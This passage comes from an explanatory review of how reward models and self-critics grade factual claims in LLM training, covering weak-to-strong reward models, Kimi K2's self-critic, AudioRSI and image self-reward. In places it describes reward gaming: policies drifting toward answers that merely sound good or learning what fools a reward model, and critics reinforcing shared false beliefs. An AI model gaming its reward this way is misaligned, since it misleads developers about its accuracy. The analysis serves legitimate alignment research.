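where the misfit is the error that the student still makes on the teacher's labels after training. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The result fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that students gained more from teachers that differed more from them.

The confidence method directly encourages disagreement by rewarding the student for being sure of its own predictions even when the labels contradict them. It raised the typical share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. The method is risky for facts because a student can be as sure of a false date as of a true one.

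The experiment is a limited guide to factual rewards for two more reasons. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and trained no policies against them. They also warn that the student models' pretraining text probably discussed many of the tasks, which would make the knowledge easier to bring out.

### When the preferences change

A developer can collect labels for only some kinds of prompt, so a reward model also has to work on kinds it was not trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether weak-to-strong reward models do this. They used three datasets of preferences for helpful answers and three for harmless ones. For each dataset, they trained a small teacher on half of the original labels, had it relabel the other half, and trained a larger student on the teacher's labels. They then tested the student on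 that dataset and on the other two of the same kind. The teacher and student were either Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters or Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Anchoring is a method the team proposes.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
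| 1B teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| 8B, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| 8B, teacher's labels with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| 8B, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The student does fairly well on HelpSteer3 and little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. The model trained on the original labels also drops, to 61.0%, so much of the fall is not due to the weak teacher. The two datasets use different labelling methods, and preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

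Le and colleagues separate the two causes by comparing each student with a model trained on the test dataset's original labels. Over all 24 tests on an unfamiliar dataset, plain students were 6.37 points behind. Models trained on the original labels of a different dataset were 5.22 points behind, so the weak labels account for only 1.15 points.

The title therefore overstates the problem with weak teachers. In the full results, the plain student beat its teacher on 22 of the 24 unfamiliar tests, and its average gain over all 24 was 2.4 points. On the datasets used for training, it beat the teacher on 9 of 12, with an average gain of 1.2 points. The main failure is that the preference itself does not transfer, and better labels of the same kind would not fix that.

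Anchoring tries to keep the student from losing useful features of the pretrained model. With q as the teacher's probability that the first answer is better, and p as the student's, the loss is

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p) + λ · D,

where D measures how far the student's internal representation of both answers has moved from that of a frozen copy, and λ is 0.0001. This cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. It did not work everywhere. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its own teacher's 59.4%.

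Again, nobody trained a policy. The closest test was picking the best of four answers in UltraFeedback, where guessing is right 25% of the time. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right 45.2% of the time without anchoring and 48.9% with it. Anchoring might also help a reward model retain stored facts, but preferences for helpful and harmless answers cannot be used to test this.

### A critic taken from the policy

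When a policy grades its own answers, the grader has as much knowledge as the model it grades, but both can shift towards answers that merely sound good. To prevent this, developers tie the grading to tasks whose answers a program can check.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K2, an open model from July 2025. Kimi's announcement separates tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics and competition programming, from tasks without them, such as writing a research report. On tasks like the report, the model acts as its own critic and grades answers against rubrics. Nain, in *Kimi K2*, a summary of the company's technical report, describes the procedure:

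1. Moonshot fine-tunes K2 on public and in-house preference data so that it can act as a critic.
2. The policy writes several answers to a general prompt.
3. The critic compares the answers in pairs against the rubrics and ranks them.
4. The policy also answers prompts with checkable answers, and the developers use the results to update the critic throughout training.

In the last step, if the critic has come to favour confident but wrong solutions, the answer key exposes the error and the update corrects it. The solutions come from the current policy, so the critic also keeps up with changes in the policy's outputs, which a reward model trained once cannot do. But this correction only works on problems that have an answer key, so for everything else the developers depend on the improvement carrying over.

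*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses the answer key differently. It trains one model to write a critique after each step of its reasoning and then judge whether its final answer is right. The model earns the critique reward when that judgement matches the answer key. The earlier critiques have no labels, so the method relies on the same reward to improve them. A correct final judgement could still reinforce a mistaken critique of an earlier step, much as correct answers reinforced false claims in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments.

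*AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about audio, makes the critic a copy of the policy's weights. The reward for one of K lines of reasoning is

R = R_outcome + α · (average result of comparing it with the other K − 1),

where R_outcome depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a comparison gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is 0.5. A wrong answer then earns at most 0.5 and a right one at least 1. The critic can decide which of two right answers is better argued, but it cannot put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. If the question had no answer key, the critic's opinion would be the whole reward.

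### Who grades the facts

Moonshot's description of Kimi uses writing a research report as an example of a task without verifiable rewards, although such a report is full of names, dates and figures that somebody could look up. Moonshot says the model's own critic provides the reward. The critic would then have to rely on its stored knowledge to judge whether a date is wrong, unless the rubric or the prompt supplies the date.

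A tutorial by the cloud provider DigitalOcean, which is weaker evidence than the developer's own account, lists faithfulness alongside mathematics, coding and safety among the areas where K2 received a reward of 1 or 0. Faithfulness usually means agreement with supplied material, so this reward could discourage invented details in a summary without affecting whether the model recalls a birth date correctly. The tutorial's examples of the self-critic's criteria are clarity, fluent conversation, objectivity and the absence of opening praise, which are mostly matters of style.

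Factual benchmarks measure how accurate a finished model is, not what graded its factual claims during training. For instance, a developer can train a model with a critic that has no reference answers, then test the model against the reference answers in SimpleQA.

### Self-grading with the evidence in view

Self-grading can work well for hallucinations about images, because the critic can look at the picture again. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had LLaVA-1.5 7B describe pictures and split the descriptions into short phrases. The same model was then asked whether each phrase matched the picture, and it agreed with an established evaluation tool on 87.4% of 3,407 samples. The reported precision and recall imply that always giving the more common answer would have scored about 62%, so the model had real skill at checking.

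The team used these verdicts to train a small reward model built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The reward model scores each phrase as LLaVA generates it. If the score is too low, the system tries other opening words and adjusts the word probabilities until a phrase passes or the system reaches a limit.

On a set of image descriptions called AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, and the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 20.1%. The descriptions became slightly less detailed, covering 48.2% of the objects present, down from 51.0%. Using CLIP's original scores, without the training on LLaVA's verdicts, raised the share of invented objects to 8.7%, so the verdicts helped.

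Zhang, Bai and colleagues left LLaVA's weights unchanged, so the policy could not learn what fools the reward model. They conclude more broadly that telling good output from bad is easier than producing it. That is plausible when the output can be checked against an image, but Song and colleagues found almost no such advantage for facts recalled from memory.

### Why skill on checkable tasks may not reach obscure facts

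Training a critic on mathematics can teach it to redo a calculation, look for a missing case, or distrust a confident tone, but it can't supply a missing fact such as a date of birth. A critic copied from the policy also shares the policy's false beliefs, and the two can reinforce each other. Suppose the policy usually writes that a minor painter was born in 1878, when the correct year is 1874. The critic shares the error, so it prefers biographies that say 1878, which makes the policy more likely to write it. If the developer then copies the policy's new weights into the critic, the critic's preference for 1878 grows stronger. Atmakuru and Goyal measured part of this loop when they found that reinforcing a false claim made models more likely to pick it later. Answer keys for mathematics would not interrupt the loop, because they don't test the painter's dates.

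Some skill could carry over from checked answers to other claims. A critic that has learned how often it is wrong when its confidence is low might give lower scores to claims it only partly remembers. Trivia questions with known answers would probably teach this better than mathematics. If the policy is right 85% of the time when it gives the same answer in all ten attempts, and 15% of the time when its answers vary, the critic can learn to score the consistent answers higher. Applied to biographies, this would resemble the conservative reward model of Kang and colleagues, but with a critic that keeps up with the policy. The critic would still approve false claims that the policy repeats every time.

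A developer could compare the two kinds of anchor by training one copy of a critic on mathematics and programming alone, and another on the same tasks plus trivia. Both copies would then judge pairs of claims from biographies the policy wrote, with the claims in each pair differing in a single fact. The developer would score well-known and obscure subjects separately. If skill on checkable tasks carries over to facts, the copy trained without trivia should improve too. If it improves only on well-known subjects, the training has helped it use facts it had already learned, and judging claims about obscure subjects still requires an outside source.
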